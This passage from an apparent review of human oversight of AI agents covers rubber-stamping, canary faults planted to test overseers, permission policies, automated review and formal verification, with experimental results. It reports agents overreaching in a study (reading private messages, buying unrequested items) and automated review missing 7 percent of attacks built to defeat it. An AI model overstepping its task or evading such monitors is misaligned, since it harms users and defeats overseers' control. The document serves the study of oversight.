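Researchers could test the missing link by following the same overseers through several rounds of training and planting known faults in the plans they review. If the loop exists, overseers should catch fewer faults of the same difficulty when plans come from later versions of the model. A comparison group reviewing plans from an unchanged version would show how much of the decline came from fatigue alone. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users tire.

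False rejections could also create a feedback loop, which Mitchell and colleagues do not discuss. If overseers reject unfamiliar plans and the company trains the model on those rejections, the model will propose fewer such plans. Its approval rate will rise, and overseers will have fewer chances to learn that some unfamiliar plans work. Professional Go players changed their minds about unusual moves after seeing programs win with them, but a program trained on the players' approval might have stopped playing those moves before anyone learned from them.

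## Ways to make approval depend on the quality of the plan

Many remedies for resistance and rubber-stamping only shift the criterion (c), so people approve more or fewer plans regardless of quality. A remedy does more good if it raises sensitivity (d′), which is how well people distinguish good plans from bad ones, or makes a useful check easier. Better approval decisions would also give companies better data for training their models.

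| What the remedy is meant to change | Examples |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Letting people adjust a proposal; warning them that the AI makes errors |
| Sensitivity | Asking for the overseer's own judgement first; prompts that force deliberation |
| Cost of checking | Automated review of actions; computer-checked results |
| What the overseer has to decide | Permission rules written in advance; trials, staged use and reversible steps |

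### Adjustments and warnings

An overseer who can change a proposal can accept part of it instead of all or none. In their 2018 experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to predict how 20 high-school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants first chose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

| Experiment | Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | People who chose the model |
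|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | None | 32% |
| Laboratory | Any change, for 10 of the 20 students | 73% |
| Laboratory | Up to 10 percentiles for each student | 76% |
| Online | None | 47% |
| Online | Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

People who could adjust the forecasts were more accurate, mainly because more of them chose to use a model that forecast better than they did. They chose before seeing any forecasts, so the experiments don't show that they accepted the right ones. Being allowed to change a forecast by two percentiles raised acceptance almost as much as being allowed to change it by ten, though two percentiles can't fix a forecast that is off by 20. In a supplementary experiment, people were also more willing to use an ordinary participant's forecasts if they could modify them. Letting people make adjustments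 therefore seems to make them more willing to approve, whether or not the source is good. Matching a system to an air traffic controller's own style also risks raising approval regardless of quality.

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) found a further drawback using the same forecasting task. Its 292 participants chose between a model and another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66 percent of the time when they had to submit its forecasts unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust them. But the adjustments made the forecasts less accurate, and people were less likely to adjust the recommendations with the largest errors. They had no information that the model lacked and received no feedback, so they had little basis for telling which forecasts were wrong. An overseer who has examined the patient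 or knows about a recent change in the project might make better corrections.

Warnings shift the criterion the other way. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified items with an AI's help. Telling people how often the AI was wrong reduced their errors in one experiment, and a general warning reduced them in another. In the third, a general warning did not stop people from following wrong suggestions, but it made them less likely to repeat the AI's bias when they later worked alone.

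A general warning does not identify which suggestions are wrong, so unless it leads people to examine each one more closely, it can only make them more suspicious of all of them.

### Asking for the overseer's judgement first

An overseer who has already worked out an answer can compare it with the AI's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether forming a judgement first protects people from wrong advice. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain each judged three defendants from witness statements. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the last case its rating contradicted the statements. Half the participants gave their own judgement before seeing the rating, and half gave it afterwards. In a separate step, everyone had to confirm the AI's rating or change it to high, medium or low.

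| Last case, in which the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement was correct | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong rating | 13.5% | 19.7% |

People judged much better before they saw the wrong rating, but seeing it removed most of that advantage. The remaining nine-point difference could be due to chance. In a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases, 31 percent of those who judged first got all three misleading cases right after seeing the AI's ratings, compared with 30 percent of those who saw the ratings first. Xu and colleagues also found about the same final accuracy in either order in their skin-diagnosis experiments.

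Few people in the first experiment adopted the AI's wrong rating. By elimination, more than two in five in each group must have changed it to "medium". An approval decision has no such middle option, so a study of approval might count most of these people as having correctly rejected the AI's rating, because they refused to confirm it. By that measure, asking people for their own judgement first made little difference.

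Agudo and colleagues suggest that people should decide first, with the AI giving a second opinion and another person or a committee settling disagreements. This would keep the AI from influencing the first judgement. It would also take more work, and it is impossible when the overseer could not have produced a plan.

This remedy might lead overseers to wrongly reject more unfamiliar plans. The MUFASA experiment offers weak evidence that people resist a strange plan mainly when they have an answer of their own, and the remedy asks them to produce one. An overseer could instead write down in advance what a sound plan must achieve and avoid, without choosing a method. That standard would not favour familiar methods, but this suggestion is untested.

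### Prompts that force deliberation

Designers can also interrupt a decision so that people think before accepting advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried three ways to do this with an AI that suggested healthier ingredients for meals. The AI misidentified the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. Some participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, some had to choose an answer first, and some had to wait 30 seconds. The researchers compared these participants with people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and with people who had no AI. The analysis covered 199 participants.

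| Identifying the ingredient highest in carbohydrates | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with a deliberation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The prompts reduced over-reliance but did not detectably improve overall accuracy. Judging by the averages, accuracy on the three quarters of meals the AI got right fell from about 72 to 67 percent. The prompts made people more inclined to reject advice, but also seem to have made them somewhat better at telling good advice from bad (d′, the signal detection measure of this ability, rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.5). Even with the prompts, people did far worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

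When the AI's advice was wrong, people did worse with systems they liked and trusted more. A company that chooses an interface by user satisfaction could therefore drop the one that best protects users from wrong advice. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the prompts raised the share of completely correct answers from 2 to 11 percent when the AI was wrong. Among other people, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be due to chance.

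Such prompts do not always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of prompt failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

The effect of a prompt may depend on what it asks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts for people reviewing plans that an AI had written for writing tasks. Asking people about a plan's assumptions reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance without increasing mental effort. If people had only become more or less willing to approve plans, one would normally have fallen and the other risen, so they seem to have become better at telling good plans from bad ones.

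A person can often check an assumption without following the rest of the method. In the example of the blocked network connection that a practitioner described to Felder and colleagues, a reviewer who asked what the plan assumed might then have consulted the other team.

### Planting known faults

An organisation can test whether a remedy has worked by mixing plans with known faults into an overseer's ordinary work and counting how many the overseer catches. It cannot tell this from approval rates. Mitchell and colleagues call the planted faults "canaries" and suggest that an overseer who misses them could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. The system must stop a planted plan from running if the overseer approves it.

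Suppose an overseer catches 6 of 40 planted faults. The estimate of H, the share of faulty plans rejected, is 15 percent. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates consistent with that result at the 95 percent level:

[H + 1.96²/2n ± 1.96 × √(H(1 − H)/n + 1.96²/4n²)] / (1 + 1.96²/n)

If an overseer catches 6 of 40 planted faults (H = .15), the 95 percent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 7 to 29 percent. The overseer clearly misses most faults of this kind, but the test is too small to detect improvement reliably. Even a rise to 12 of 40 after retraining could be due to chance. An organisation would need about 120 planted faults before retraining and another 120 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 15 to 30 percent.

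The organisation should also plant sound plans that use unfamiliar methods. If the overseer rejects 6 out of 40 of these too, d′ is 0, and the overseer cannot tell the faulty plans from the sound ones. If the overseer rejects only 2, d′ is about 0.6.

Planting faults might also help overseers stay attentive. If one real plan in 1,000 is faulty, adding two planted faults per 100 plans makes faults about 20 times as common, so an overseer who checks will sometimes find one. But overseers may learn to recognise the planted plans instead of learning to find real faults. People can also only plant kinds of faults they already know about, so the test gives little evidence of whether overseers would catch mistakes that nobody has thought of. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge performance.

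### Permission rules written in advance

People can write rules for whole classes of action before an AI agent starts, instead of approving its actions one at a time. This should leave them fewer prompts to read and let them decide when they aren't waiting for a task to finish. Yan (2026) tested the idea in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software.

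Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. It proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. Another saw only the 10 actions that a model referred to them. A third set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

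| | Approved each action | Model referred some actions | Wrote rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95 percent interval, 8.1 to 32.1 points). The rule writers saw fewer prompts but did not save a detectable amount of time, counting the time they spent writing rules.

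The main reason is that they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the task. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

The reason this group approved so much more when prompted is less clear. The most cautious people may have chosen "never" and so seen fewer prompts, but that cannot explain the whole difference. Even if participants would have denied all 46 overreaching actions that their rules settled in advance, they would still have approved 54 percent overall, compared with 40 percent among people who reviewed each action. Perhaps having written rules made them feel protected, but the experiment did not test this.

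Overreach also differs somewhat from a faulty proposal. Almost everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, for example, and a real traveller might welcome that call. The simulation had no real consequences, and a rule covering all spending may have been too broad for anyone to choose sensibly between "allow" and "never". Yan suggests offering narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one particular person, and showing users how many prompts an "ask" rule is likely to produce.

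### Automated review or better support for people

In the group in Yan's experiment that received referrals from a model, the model sent all seven overreaching actions to a person, so the group's results do not show how well automated review works alone. The automated check that Anthropic compared with professional testers allows or blocks commands without referring them to a person. Adding the testers' review would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, because the testers blocked just 6 of the 116 that the check allowed.

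Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automated review. Users chose which to use, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In a separate test, automated review missed 7 percent of attacks designed to defeat it, even after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

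The command test measured how many dangerous actions the check blocked, but not how many harmless ones it blocked. The check also looked for destructive or unauthorised commands, which is a narrower task than judging whether an unfamiliar plan is good.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that human overseers need support because they lose the skills oversight requires when they stop practising them, and because some failures become visible only in the situation where an agent is working. They recommend regular practice without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and giving the approval decision to someone who does not benefit from the plan. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns documents for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise.

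They would also automate checks that need no judgement, so the disagreement is over how much judgement remains. A machine can detect a command that deletes a database, but only the user may know whether "old branches" included those on the shared server. The evidence for automated review is stronger for recognisably dangerous commands, while the proposals for human support draw on research into separate measures that have not been tested together.

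If automated review removes the routine prompts, people could spend more time on the remaining decisions. But those decisions would be harder, and people would have had less practice making them.

### Accepting a result without following the method

An overseer does not always need to understand a method, because a reliable check of the result is sometimes enough. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A person reading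 one line a second for eight hours a day would need more than a year and a half to finish it. The communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks.

Lean relies on a small program called a kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows by fixed logical rules from what came before. Whether the step looks elegant, strange or pointless makes no difference. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Autonomous Research Agents* that such a kernel takes few resources to run and "cannot be talked into a false accept". In the earlier model of when checking is worthwhile, a check then uses very few resources and its chance of catching a logical error comes close to 1.

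But the kernel does not check whether the formal statement expresses what people meant. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function (a point where the function equals zero) has a real part of one half, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If someone had accidentally restricted the formal statement to points with a real part above 1, where the function has no zeros, the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a short proof of it. People therefore still have to confirm that the statement and its definitions match the conjecture. That is a much smaller job than reading 17 million lines, and mathematicians can do it without understanding how the proof works.

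Outside mathematics, a measurement can sometimes play a similar role. Ding and colleagues describe an automated laboratory that varied how it made thin films, measured each film's conductivity, and found workable conditions that nobody had tested before. Researchers could judge a recipe by the measured conductivity, whether or not the recipe seemed plausible to them. But each measurement covered only one property of one sample, and did not show that the recipe would work under other conditions.

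Software tests give weaker assurance because they cover only the cases someone thought to try. Ding and colleagues also warn that one well-checked part of a piece of work can make the unchecked parts seem more credible. A computer can confirm that a business plan's sums are correct and its schedule has no clashes, but this doesn't show that customers will buy the product.

### When no check is available beforehand

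Medical treatments and business plans rarely allow a check like Lean's because their success depends on future events and on facts that no one can fully write down. A doctor can verify that a dose is within a safe range but cannot prove that the patient will recover. Ding and colleagues make the same point about AI systems that predict clinical trial results. Before the trial takes place, a reviewer can confirm that the cited evidence exists, but has no result to compare with the prediction.

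A randomised trial can show whether a method works even if no one understands it. Doctors could follow the AI's recommendations for half of a group of patients, treat the other half as usual, and compare survival. If the AI reduced deaths from 30 to 25 percent, the trial would need about 1,250 patients in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A favourable result would justify using the method on average, but it would not identify the patients for whom the AI's advice was wrong. A company can rarely test its strategy this way because it can't launch the same business many times.

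Carrying out a plan in stages reduces the possible loss instead. With a loss (L) of 9 and a benefit (B) of 1, the threshold for approval, L / (L + B), is 90 percent. If the organisation first carries out a tenth of the plan, it risks a loss of only 0.9. If this pilot always reveals a fault in time to stop, the threshold falls to 0.9 / 1.9, or about 47 percent. An overseer could then reasonably try an unfamiliar plan that would be too risky to approve all at once.

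The benefit is smaller if the pilot can miss the fault. If it reveals a fault only half the time, the expected loss from a faulty plan is 0.9 + 0.5 × 8.1, or 4.95, and the threshold is about 83 percent. A pilot can easily miss faults that appear only after a long time or at a large scale. A one-week pilot in one shop may show whether customers dislike a new price, but not whether competitors will respond when every shop adopts it.

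Reversible steps reduce the loss in a similar way, because the loss is then mainly the work of undoing a bad action. For reversible actions by agents, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or an option to undo the action afterwards. A deleted file can be restored from a backup, but a private message cannot be taken back once the recipient has read it. A drug dose may also be impossible to withdraw once given, although the doctor can often start with a small one and watch how the patient responds.
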